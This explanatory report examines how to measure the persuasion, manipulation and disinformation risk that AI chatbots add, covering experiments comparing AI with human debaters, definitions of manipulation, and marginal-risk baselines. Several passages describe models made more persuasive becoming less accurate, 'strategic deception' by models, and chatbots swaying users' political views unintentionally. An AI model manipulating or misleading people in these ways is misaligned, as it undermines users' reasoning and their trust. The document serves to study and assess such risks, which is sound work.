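# Measuring What AI Models Add to Persuasion, Manipulation and Disinformation Risk

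## Persuasion, manipulation, disinformation and marginal risk

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write persuasive text and hold persuasive conversations. Researchers and governments worry that people will use them to sway elections, run scams and spread falsehoods, and that chatbots may shift their users' opinions without anyone intending it. Advertisers, campaigners, propagandists and scammers changed people's minds long before these models existed, so the open question is how much harm the models add. So far, the evidence from laboratory studies is much stronger than the evidence from everyday life. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review, found that AI-generated content changes people's beliefs in experiments but found little evidence that it manipulates people at scale, according to Inside Privacy's *International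 AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had UK adults rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a language model for about nine minutes. Their three experiments covered 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 issues. When the researchers instructed a model to rely on facts and evidence, the conversation moved people 10.6 points on average towards the position the model argued for.

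We can't tell from that number alone whether the model harmed those people. We would also want to know whether the arguments were accurate, whether the new opinion lasted, whether anyone was worse off for holding it, and whether a newspaper column or a friend would have persuaded the same people just as much. The study partly addresses the first two questions. The instructions and training methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, one of the models, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

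### How to read an experimental result

The 10.6 points come from an experiment that randomly assigned participants to a persuasive conversation (the treatment) or to a control condition without one. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so any difference between them afterwards comes from the treatment or from luck. Comparing people's answers before and after the chat would not be enough, since some people change an answer just because a researcher has asked them twice.

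Control conditions vary a good deal between studies. In the 2025 experiments, the control group had no persuasive conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic. Other researchers give the control group one-sided written arguments, which are themselves a form of persuasion. Two studies can therefore report quite different effects for equally persuasive models.

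A percentage point (pp) is one unit on the 0–100 scale. An average shift of 10.6 points could mean that everyone moved a little, or that a fifth of people moved 53 points and the rest did not move. It does not mean that 10.6% of people changed sides. Where the outcome is yes or no, a percentage point is one person in a hundred. A gain in points is also different from a percentage increase. In the 2025 study, a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible produced a shift of 8.3 points. The instruction to use facts added 2.3 points, which made the model 27% more persuasive.

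Researchers report a confidence interval around each estimate because chance affects every result. If they ran the same experiment many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. In the 2026 experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, researchers asked participants for their opinions again five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, with an interval from −1.1 to 1.9. The AI's interval lies above zero, so some effect probably survived. The humans' interval includes zero, so the researchers could not detect a remaining effect, though there may have been one. Confidence intervals account only for chance, not for the possibility that paid survey volunteers respond differently from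 voters at large.

### Fair and unfair persuasion

Much of the vocabulary for the rest comes from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). A Google DeepMind team restated that paper's definitions and built measurements on them in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026).

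Persuasion here means any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour through communication, by fair or unfair means. It excludes coercion, where a threat removes any real choice. Some philosophers use the word only for fair means. The wider meaning is more practical for experiments, because a person or model instructed to change someone's mind will probably mix fair and unfair means, as Jones and Bergen (2024) point out in their review of the field, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*.

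Rational persuasion, the fair kind, offers people relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and leaves them free to weigh these. Manipulation bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief, but a guilt trip can manipulate someone without any false statement.

The 2024 version, by El-Sayed and colleagues, defines manipulative output by its likely effect on the reader's decision-making. The 2026 version, by Akbulut and colleagues, instead refers to "deliberately" getting round a person's capacity to reason. It is unclear what "deliberately" means for a language model, since philosophers disagree about whether such systems have intentions. Jones and Bergen avoid this problem by counting any output that induces false beliefs as deception, including a chatbot's accidental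 inventions. They use "strategic deception" for the narrower case of a model that misleads selectively, depending on its instructions or rewards.

Disinformation is easier to define, since the intent belongs to whoever spreads it. It is false or misleading content that someone spreads in order to deceive. If a chatbot invents a crime statistic, it has made an error, but a campaigner who publishes the statistic knowing it is invented is spreading disinformation. An influence operation is a coordinated campaign, often covert, to shift the opinions or behaviour of a target audience. It may use disinformation, but a network of fake accounts can also post ordinary opinions and deceive people only about who is writing. The information environment is the set of sources, platforms, habits and institutions through which a population gets and judges information.

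None of these definitions makes persuasion bad in itself. People pay for coaching and weight-loss programmes because they want someone to talk them into better habits. In the essay *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin, one of the lead researchers on the 2025 study, argues that a chatbot is not obviously doing harm when it wins voters over with accurate information and reasonable arguments. The introduction to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* notes that language models can talk people out of conspiracy theories, but that malicious users can also have them promote such theories.

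True statements can mislead. If burglaries in a city fell in nine years out of ten, and a chatbot arguing against the police budget mentions only the year they rose, its claim is accurate but readers will be misled about the trend. El-Sayed and colleagues list such cherry-picking among the mechanisms of persuasion that can do harm, and Jones and Bergen concede that selective use of facts leaves no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation.

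Framing raises the same difficulty. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people decided whether to alter US defence spending while talking to a neutral chatbot or to one of two that framed the issue around particular values. The value-framed chatbots changed people's budget choices without overt partisanship or misinformation. It is arguable whether this was manipulation, since almost any description of a defence budget stresses some values over others.

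### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from persuasion. Process harm is the damage manipulation does to a person's ability to reason and decide for themselves. Outcome harm is the damage caused by the resulting belief or act.

An unfair process and a harmful outcome can each occur without the other. In one of their examples, someone gives good reasons for feeding a child a nutritious meal, but neither party knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient, so fair persuasion leads to harm. In another, sound advice about a healthier diet ends in an eating disorder. Conversely, a chatbot could improve a smoker's health by frightening them into quitting with invented test results, but it would still have subverted their judgement. Philosophers call a wrong of this sort *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against the act but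 other considerations can outweigh it. Many real conversations mix fair and unfair persuasion. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence about exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session.

Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves process harm, even when it fails. A sceptic could reply that a guilt trip does no harm if nobody heeds it. There is still a practical case for looking at the process, because a developer can check for manipulative tactics before releasing a model, whereas bad outcomes depend heavily on the person. Counting calories, for example, helps one user but endangers another who is already underweight.

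The DeepMind team therefore measures two things. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, under given instructions. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after contact with the model, compared with a control condition. In their experiments, more manipulation did not reliably produce more change. Efficacy is only a proxy for outcome harm, because it includes changes produced by fair arguments and because researchers cannot ethically inflict serious harm on participants to test whether a model could cause it. The 10.6 points in the British study measure efficacy.

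### Three routes from a model to an audience

A propagandist can use a model to write posts, articles or comments, which the audience reads without ever interacting with the model. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small group that floods platforms with misleading AI-written content, making a view appear more or less popular than it is. A model could matter even if it wrote no better than a hired writer, because it is faster and cheaper. Jones and Bergen cite a conjecture by Josh Goldstein and colleagues that lower costs would enlarge existing influence operations and draw in new actors.

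A campaign can also have the model talk directly with the people it wants to persuade. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), an NPR report, describes American companies whose bots answer voters' text messages, some in the candidate's style. A person almost always writes the first message, and the bot takes over if the voter replies. One company, Convos, took on the job of messaging more than a million voters in a Wisconsin Supreme Court race for a Democratic-aligned group, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. Another, Vector Political, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one per hundred texts.

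These figures come from the vendors themselves, but they illustrate why exposure needs to be measured separately from persuasion. Exposure is whether a person receives a message and attends to it. Most experiments pay or require participants to attend to the message, which is known as forced exposure. Voters can ignore a text message, and Vector Political estimates that only 5–10% of people respond.

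Finally, an ordinary assistant can shift its users' views even when nobody has set out to persuade them. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which popular chatbots' summaries of historical events, given in answer to simple questions, influenced readers' social and political opinions. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that this happened even when the summaries were factually accurate. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* reports that biased chatbots also swayed political opinions in a University of Washington study of 299 Republicans and Democrats. Unintended influence is not disinformation, because no one means to deceive, and it is manipulation only under a definition that does not require intent. But hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose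 chatbots every week, so even a slight lean could matter if the popular models shared it.

Evidence about one route does not fully apply to another. For example, Akbulut and colleagues test a model that tries to influence the person it is talking to, and they explicitly exclude its use to produce campaign material. A reassuring result on their test would be little evidence about the risk of people using the model to write propaganda.

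### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the expected harm with a model available minus the expected harm without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, applied the idea to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's monitoring. They examined seven kinds of deliberate misuse, including disinformation, and found that past studies had mostly not established how much open-weight models raise the risk beyond what closed models, or older technology such as web search, already allow.

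An absolute effect such as the 10.6 points does not measure marginal risk either. It measures agreement, some of which may be harmless or even well founded. It also compares a persuasive conversation with none, when participants might well have met another persuader. In the 2026 experiments, elite human debaters moved participants 8.3 points relative to the neutral-chat control, and AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. For a campaign that would otherwise have hired debaters of that quality, the 4.6 points are closer to what the AI added per conversation than its full effect is.

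Jones and Bergen raise the possibility that models add almost no marginal risk, either because human messages are already as persuasive as messages can be or because AI-written content on opposing sides cancels out. Marginal risk can even be negative if a fairly accurate chatbot replaces more misleading advertising.

The absolute effect can also understate the risk. A bot that costs very little to run may talk to people whom no canvasser would have visited. These people would otherwise have heard nothing, so the whole effect on each of them counts toward the marginal risk, multiplied by the number of people reached. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore list as a question for future research how often, and for whom, AI persuasion displaces other persuasion rather than adding to it.

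## Choosing the counterfactual and calculating the difference

Researchers can observe at most one version of a campaign, either with a language model or without one. Every estimate of marginal risk therefore depends on reconstructing the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened otherwise.

### Six steps for assessing a misuse

Kapoor and colleagues adapted threat modelling, a practice from computer security, into six steps for making this comparison. First, the analyst identifies the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. Second, the analyst describes the existing risk, meaning the harm this misuse already does without open-weight models, and third, the existing defences, from spam filters to criminal law. Fourth, the analyst looks for evidence of marginal risk by asking whether the model lets attackers do something new or get past defences that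 currently stop them. Fifth, the analyst judges how easily society could defend itself against any new risk, since platforms and police will adapt and may use AI themselves. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how quickly models will improve.

The third step can show that a model adds less risk than an impressive demonstration suggests. For instance, a model may write a convincing fraudulent email, but email filters can catch such messages whether a person or a model wrote them.

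For disinformation, Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to a 2023 study by Musser, which modelled how much money language models could save a propagandist. They found that Musser identified the threat clearly and stated several of his assumptions. He gave examples of Chinese and Russian operations but measured them by number of posts rather than their effect on people. He mentioned social media companies' defences without examining how well they work. On marginal risk, he showed that models make content cheaper to produce, but not that propagandists want more content, that the content works in the real world, or that open-weight models help anyone evade existing defences.

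He also left out the cost of distribution. A propagandist has to maintain fake accounts and keep the platforms' moderators from catching them, which Kapoor and colleagues think probably costs far more than the writing. If, hypothetically, writing took 10% of an operation's budget and distribution took the rest, free text would cut the total cost by only 10%.

This judgment applies only to one study's evidence, and Kapoor and colleagues say that a gap in a study does not make its analysis wrong. When they applied the framework to sexual images altered without the subject's consent, they found considerable marginal risk, because open-weight models let people with no technical skill make images of a specific person. They found little marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, where attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. These findings date from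 early 2024, and models have improved greatly since. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

The fifth step is also relevant to deciding how to respond to a risk. In a letter to the US Commerce Department published by Stanford HAI (2024), several of the same researchers suggested that the best places to intervene may be downstream of the model. For an influence operation, that would probably mean finding and removing networks of fake accounts, which works against both human-written and AI-written posts.

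### Plausibility, performance and observed use

A study like Musser's, even if sound, can leave most of the question open because different methods address different parts of it. In *The PPOu Framework* (2024), Goldstein, of Georgetown University, and Sastry, then at OpenAI, sort the evidence into three stages. Plausibility is whether a system can do the harmful task at all, performance is how well it does it, and observed use is whether people actually use it that way.

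Testers usually establish plausibility by red-teaming, which means trying to misuse the system as an adversary would. One success is enough to establish it, but a failure is harder to interpret, since a better prompt or extra training might have brought out the ability. Testers learn very little from this stage when the risk is persuasion, because almost any current chatbot can argue for a position.

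Performance includes reliability, cost and ease of use as well as output quality, and the baseline is whatever the attacker already has. Goldstein and Sastry argue that bad actors are unlikely to choose a system that offers no advantage over the alternatives. Experiments can measure part of that advantage. In one experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, Kreps and Kriner sent letters written by humans and by AI to 7,132 US state legislators, who answered the AI's letters only a few percent less often. But researchers can't ethically give a new model to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organisation, to see how its staff use it.

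Studying observed use avoids guesswork about what attackers would do. Companies can monitor their own models, journalists can interview the people who run disinformation businesses, and researchers can compile databases of incidents. But covert operations try to stay hidden, and the ones that investigators catch may be unlike the ones they miss. A company may also be unable to tell from a single political post whether its user is a propagandist, because that depends on where the post goes and under whose name. A lack of misuse today is weak evidence about the next model, which may be good enough that attackers decide to use it.

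### Estimating a scenario with and without a model

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, put numbers on the comparison. They choose a set of scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method, and break each scenario into four quantities:

*expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

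They first estimate these quantities for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI, using historical rates and incident reports. They then choose benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that indicate what a model can do. Experts estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had a model able to solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two limits. The experts discuss their answers and revise them. A computer simulation then repeatedly draws values from the estimates and combines them to produce a range for the total harm.

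An attempt usually involves several steps, and if all of them must succeed, their probabilities multiply. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an influence operation has a 95% chance of producing convincing posts, a 20% chance of keeping its accounts online and a 10% chance of finding an audience. Its overall chance of success is 1.9%. A model that always produced convincing posts would raise this to 2%, while one that doubled the chance of keeping accounts online would raise it to 3.8%. A model can therefore write very well and add very little if the operation could already produce convincing posts. Murray and colleagues do not estimate AI's contribution to steps that attackers already complete more than 85% of the time.

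The result also depends on how many attackers adopt the model. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), defines marginal risk as the risk added when every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI. This probably overstates the present risk if some attackers don't yet do so. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) offers a finer comparison by modelling the same chain of events with no AI, with AI in some steps, and with AI in every step where it is feasible. A campaign that uses a chatbot to draft posts but has people run the accounts is an example of AI in some steps.

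Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover harmful manipulation, but they have tested it thoroughly only on cyberattacks. In one check, they secretly altered three of the twelve baseline probabilities sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. An expert on propaganda probably could not spot such changes, because ransomware leaves a record of payments, but nobody has a comparable record of how many people a propaganda campaign deceived or how much that harmed them. The method also treats the number of attackers as independent of their chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. Murray and colleagues do not claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up through cascading effects, which probably include a gradual loss of trust in the news.

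### The arithmetic of a campaign

For a single persuasion campaign, a simpler calculation is more useful:

*minds changed = people targeted × share exposed × effect per exposure × share of the effect that lasts*

The effect per exposure here is the proportion of exposed people who change their minds. All the figures in the following example are invented. A campaign with human writers targets 1,000,000 people. It reaches 5% of them, changes the minds of 5% of those it reaches, and keeps 10% of that effect:

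1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 250 changed minds

The organisers could use a chatbot instead. It is twice as persuasive, so it changes the minds of 10% of those it talks to, but only 1% of the targets are willing to have a conversation with it:

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 100 changed minds

An experiment with paid participants would find the chatbot twice as good as the human writers, but the campaign does worse with the chatbot because it reaches too few of the targets. The chatbot would have to reach 2.5% of them to match the human campaign.

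The chatbot's marginal risk here is zero, not minus 150, because organisers who know these figures and can choose will keep the old method and still change 250 minds. The chatbot gives them an added option, which can't leave them worse off because they can decline it. If *H* is the number of minds that the human campaign changes and *C* the number that the chatbot changes, the chatbot adds the larger of *H* and *C*, minus *H*, which here is 250 − 250 = 0.

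The option becomes valuable in other circumstances. A small group that can't afford writers would change 100 minds with the chatbot instead of none. If the chatbot campaign cost a tenth as much as the human one, organisers with enough new audiences could run it ten times for the same money and change 1,000 minds. They could also use both methods, with people writing the posts and the chatbot answering anyone who replies. A fair estimate should therefore be based on the best use an attacker could make of the model, which may not be a straight swap for human writers. Attackers can also misjudge, and some may get worse results by adopting a chatbot because it is fashionable.

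The floor of zero applies only to what the attackers gain. The same models may help platforms detect fake accounts or help voters check a claim, so the total harm they add to society could be negative.

The effect per exposure in the formula is the proportion of people who change their minds, not an average shift in points, and it must be measured in the kind of people the campaign reaches. If the people who open political messages mostly agree with them already, an effect measured under forced exposure will be too high, and so will the share that lasts. The result is a number of changed minds, and the harm they lead to still has to be estimated.

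### Five possible baselines

Human writers are only one possible baseline. Suppose a developer releases a better chatbot, and the same campaign would change 300 minds with it. The invented figures below show how much the chatbot appears to add against different baselines.

| What the campaign would use otherwise | Minds changed otherwise | Difference the new chatbot makes |
|---|---|---|
| No message at all | 0 | 300 |
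| Existing tools, such as templates and bulk messaging | 200 | 100 |
| Human writers | 250 | 50 |
| The developer's previous release | 270 | 30 |
| A rival or open-weight model | 290 | 10 |

Each of the five differences is correct, but for a different question. Comparing the chatbot with no message shows whether it persuades anyone. This comparison matches the real counterfactual only for people no one would otherwise have contacted. For organisers who could use any of the alternatives, the relevant figure is 10, because without the chatbot they would have picked the best one. A government that wants to know how AI as a whole has changed political persuasion needs the comparison with human writers or older tools.

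Researchers also need to define each baseline precisely, since "human writers" could mean elite debaters or contractors paid by the post. Goldstein and Sastry anticipated that once models matched the most persuasive people, researchers might have to compare models with other models instead, and AI beat elite debaters in the 2026 experiments. Human writers now use chatbots too, which makes a purely human baseline harder to find.

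A comparison with a rival's model depends on how long that model remains available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a company can withdraw a closed model quickly, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. An open-weight release that adds almost no risk beyond a closed rival today could add a great deal later if the rival's developer tightens its safeguards or shuts the model down.

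Developers do not use a common baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list four that appear in the field: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* groups baselines into two kinds. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Its review of safety policies found that developers were inconsistent about which kind they meant. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that it is also unclear whether a company's baseline should include its own existing systems or only those of its competitors.

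The same paper recommends stating the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Likewise, a model that makes campaigns 10% more effective adds 25 changed minds to a campaign that would have changed 250, and 100,000 to one that would have changed a million.

### The moving baseline

A developer that compares each model with the one before it moves the baseline at every release. Suppose that five releases in a row each add 10% to the risk. The increases compound:

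1.10 × 1.10 × 1.10 × 1.10 × 1.10 ≈ 1.61

After the fifth release, the risk is 61% higher than at the start, though no comparison with the previous release showed an increase of more than 10%. In the example campaign, 250 changed minds would have become about 403. If the developer had a rule to stop and reconsider at an increase of 20%, comparisons with the original starting point would trigger it at the second release, when the total increase reached 21%, but comparisons with the previous release never would.

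Small increases are also hard to detect. Suppose a new release raises the effect per exposure from 5% to 5.5%. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 31,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. With far fewer, they would probably report no significant difference, and the same could happen with each of the next four releases. If each release raised the effect by a tenth, the fifth would reach 8.05%. Detecting the difference between that and the original 5% would take only about 1,000 people per group.

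Several sources call this the boiling-frog problem, after the story of a frog that does not notice its water heating up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concludes that companies or regulators must first set a stable level of tolerable risk, then judge marginal increases against it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that with shifting baselines, absolute risk could rise undetected across the industry.

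Fixing the baseline also has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says static standards are clear and consistent but could handicap a developer whose competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. A fixed baseline also becomes harder to reproduce over time, because researchers in 2026 can't recruit an audience that has never encountered a chatbot, even if they can still run an old model.

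### Arguments over marginal analysis

Marginal risk matters mainly because it describes what an intervention could change. Restricting a model prevents only the harm that people would not have done by other means, and a government that ignored this could impose heavy burdens for almost no benefit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* therefore prefers marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger rather than creating a new one, a description that fits disinformation well.

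Marginal risk is also usually easier to measure, as Williams and colleagues note. Nobody knows how many people propaganda deceives each year, but researchers can randomly assign people to read human-written or AI-written propaganda and compare the results. *MARIA* (2025), a framework for assessing AI systems when the correct answers are unavailable, also favours comparison with the existing process, arguing that absolute thresholds are rarely workable.

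Critics mostly object to using marginal risk as a justification. In the blog post *marginal risk is bs*, David Krueger imagines a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The existence of another equally careless laboratory would not make the first one's conduct acceptable. He adds that a developer can shrink any marginal risk by taking smaller steps more often, and that ten companies each adding 1% a month would together add 10%. He also thinks the approach undermines cooperation, because developers should be agreeing not to build dangerous systems at all.

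Krueger writes about catastrophes, where the moral case against "everyone else is doing it" is strongest. His point about addition only partly applies to persuasion. After a commenter challenged another of his calculations, he conceded that when several systems could each cause the same disaster, one more adds less risk than simple addition would give. Similarly, ten chatbots can't deceive one voter ten times about the same fact, but their effects do add up if they have separate audiences.

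The choice of counterfactual matters most for ordinary assistants that shift opinions unintentionally. Several developers' safety rules let them take rivals' releases into account, on the reasoning that a model adds little risk if it only matches what is already available. Williams and colleagues reply that some risks grow with the number of users. If a rival's chatbot has a political slant and ten million users, a second chatbot with the same slant and ten million users of its own doubles the number of people exposed, unless those people would otherwise have used the rival's. They also doubt that a company can judge a competitor's model accurately, since it may not know the competitor's safeguards and struggles to assess its own.

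*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also warns of circularity: if each company includes in its baseline the systems it expects competitors to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Williams and colleagues observe that aviation regulators would be unlikely to let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had more fatal crashes. European transport regulation also compares risks, but it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Because this stricter rule permits no increase in risk, small increases can't accumulate into a large one.

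Most of these objections are compatible with measuring marginal risk, as long as nobody treats a small difference as permission to release a model. A developer could report two figures for each release. Comparing the model with the best one already available would indicate what withholding it might achieve, and comparing it with a fixed pre-AI baseline would indicate how far total risk had risen. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* asks developers at least to state which kind of baseline they are using, and to prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. This does not necessarily require weaker models. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that better defences and a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. In the campaign formula, a platform that halved the share of people exposed would cancel out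 a doubling of the effect per exposure.

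## Experiments that compare AI with human persuaders

For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited champion debaters and professional fundraisers, a demanding human baseline. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. They preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

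### How the contest worked

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a randomly chosen partner, and then rated the proposal again. The partner was an AI persuader, a human persuader or, in the control condition, a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. Because the control group also chatted, any difference in opinion between the groups should come from the attempt to persuade rather than from having a conversation. Conversations with persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Nobody could copy and paste, so human persuaders could not paste in a chatbot's replies.

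The AI persuaders were six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All had instructions to argue from facts and evidence, the approach that had worked best in the 2025 study of 19 models.

The researchers recruited four groups of human persuaders. The first was 132 ordinary workers from Prolific, a website for paid surveys, who earned £12 an hour, with £10 extra for the top tenth. To find more talented persuaders, the researchers also held a three-week tournament for 1,154 other Prolific workers and invited roughly the best tenth to compete. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policies everyone would argue about, had three weeks' notice and did an average of eight hours' paid research. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, earned £140 an hour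 and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

All the skilled groups competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000. The tournament winners and the debaters also received a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by the ratio of their persuasive effect to the AI's. Someone half as persuasive as the AI would have earned £7.50, and the debaters averaged about £8.50.

For the second experiment, 43 debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place.

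### The size of AI's lead

All figures in the table are percentage points on the 0–100 agreement scale.

| What AI competed against | Effect of the alternative, relative to a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral chat | 0 | 13.9 |
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 or 6.0 |
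| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters, with AI held to human speed and message length | 9.7 | 0.0 |

Each figure in the last column is the marginal effect of AI against a different baseline. AI might add close to 14 points per conversation for a campaign that would otherwise contact nobody, about 8 for one that relies on untrained volunteers and about 6 for one that employs professional canvassers. Despite the zero in the last row, a slowed-down AI could still make a difference to a campaign, because very few campaigns can hire champion debaters and a chatbot can talk to thousands of people at once.

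AI's lead over the elite debaters has two values because the researchers analysed the same conversations in two ways. The 4.6 comes from a statistical model that pools the first three experiments and estimates a single average effect for AI. The 6.0, almost a third larger, comes from a version that estimates AI's effect separately in each experiment, so it compares the debaters with the AI in the same experiment. Both are defensible. The table uses both, so the last column does not always equal 13.9 minus the middle one.

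The choice also affects how useful coaching looks. The like-for-like comparison is a fall from 6.0 to 4.1, whereas comparing 4.6 with 4.1 would suggest that coaching barely helped. The direct estimate of the debaters' improvement is 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the researchers could not confirm that coaching made them more persuasive. The debaters did change how they argued, writing messages that were 19% longer and making 54% more factual claims.

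Because an average can hide a few exceptional persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, counting the coached debaters twice. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI average, and the highest was 9.9 points. This method pulls extreme estimates towards the group average, which makes outliers harder to find. Without that adjustment, three persuaders appeared significantly better than AI, but chance alone would have produced about 16.

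AI also won over more opponents. Of the participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the human groups.

### Speed and the number of claims

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To test whether these differences explained the AI's lead, the researchers restricted some of the AI persuaders in the second experiment to roughly the debaters' speed and message length.

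Delaying the replies was easy, but the models followed word limits only loosely. The researchers therefore reset the target length every day:

*new target = (debaters' average − share of sample collected × model's average so far) ÷ (1 − share of sample collected)*

Suppose the debaters averaged 51 words, and a model averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. Its new target for the remaining 60% would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words.

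The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one and no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Participants talked to both versions for about the same number of turns, so the restricted version's lower persuasiveness did not come from people leaving early.

The researchers think the explanation is claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and restricted AI about 12. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. The restriction lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered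 ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood by only six or seven.

This is good evidence that AI's output rate matters, but weaker evidence that AI is persuasive because it makes more claims. The restriction changed message length, delay and number of claims together, and nobody randomly assigned persuaders to make a certain number of claims. Even if the number of claims matters, it is unclear why. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

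### Training, personalisation and accuracy

The 2025 study of 76,977 people also linked persuasion to information, with each additional claim associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion across its prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested ways to make models more persuasive, several of which involved post-training, the adjustments made after a model's initial training.

The most successful method used a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the best predicted score. For two open-weight Llama models, this added 2.3 points to a baseline effect of 7.3. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model. Training on transcripts of the most persuasive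 conversations had no detectable effect on persuasion.

The same method added only 0.6 points to commercial models, which started at 9.8, so it narrowed the gap between them and the small Llama model. People can run the Llama model on their own computers, so restricting a leading company's chatbot may prevent less harm than it seems to.

Developers' own post-training can matter even more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. This difference is larger than the gain the researchers predicted from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power.

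Personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive. Giving them information about the participant, such as their age, party and reasons for their view, added 0.43 points to a baseline of 8.5, and no method of personalising added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

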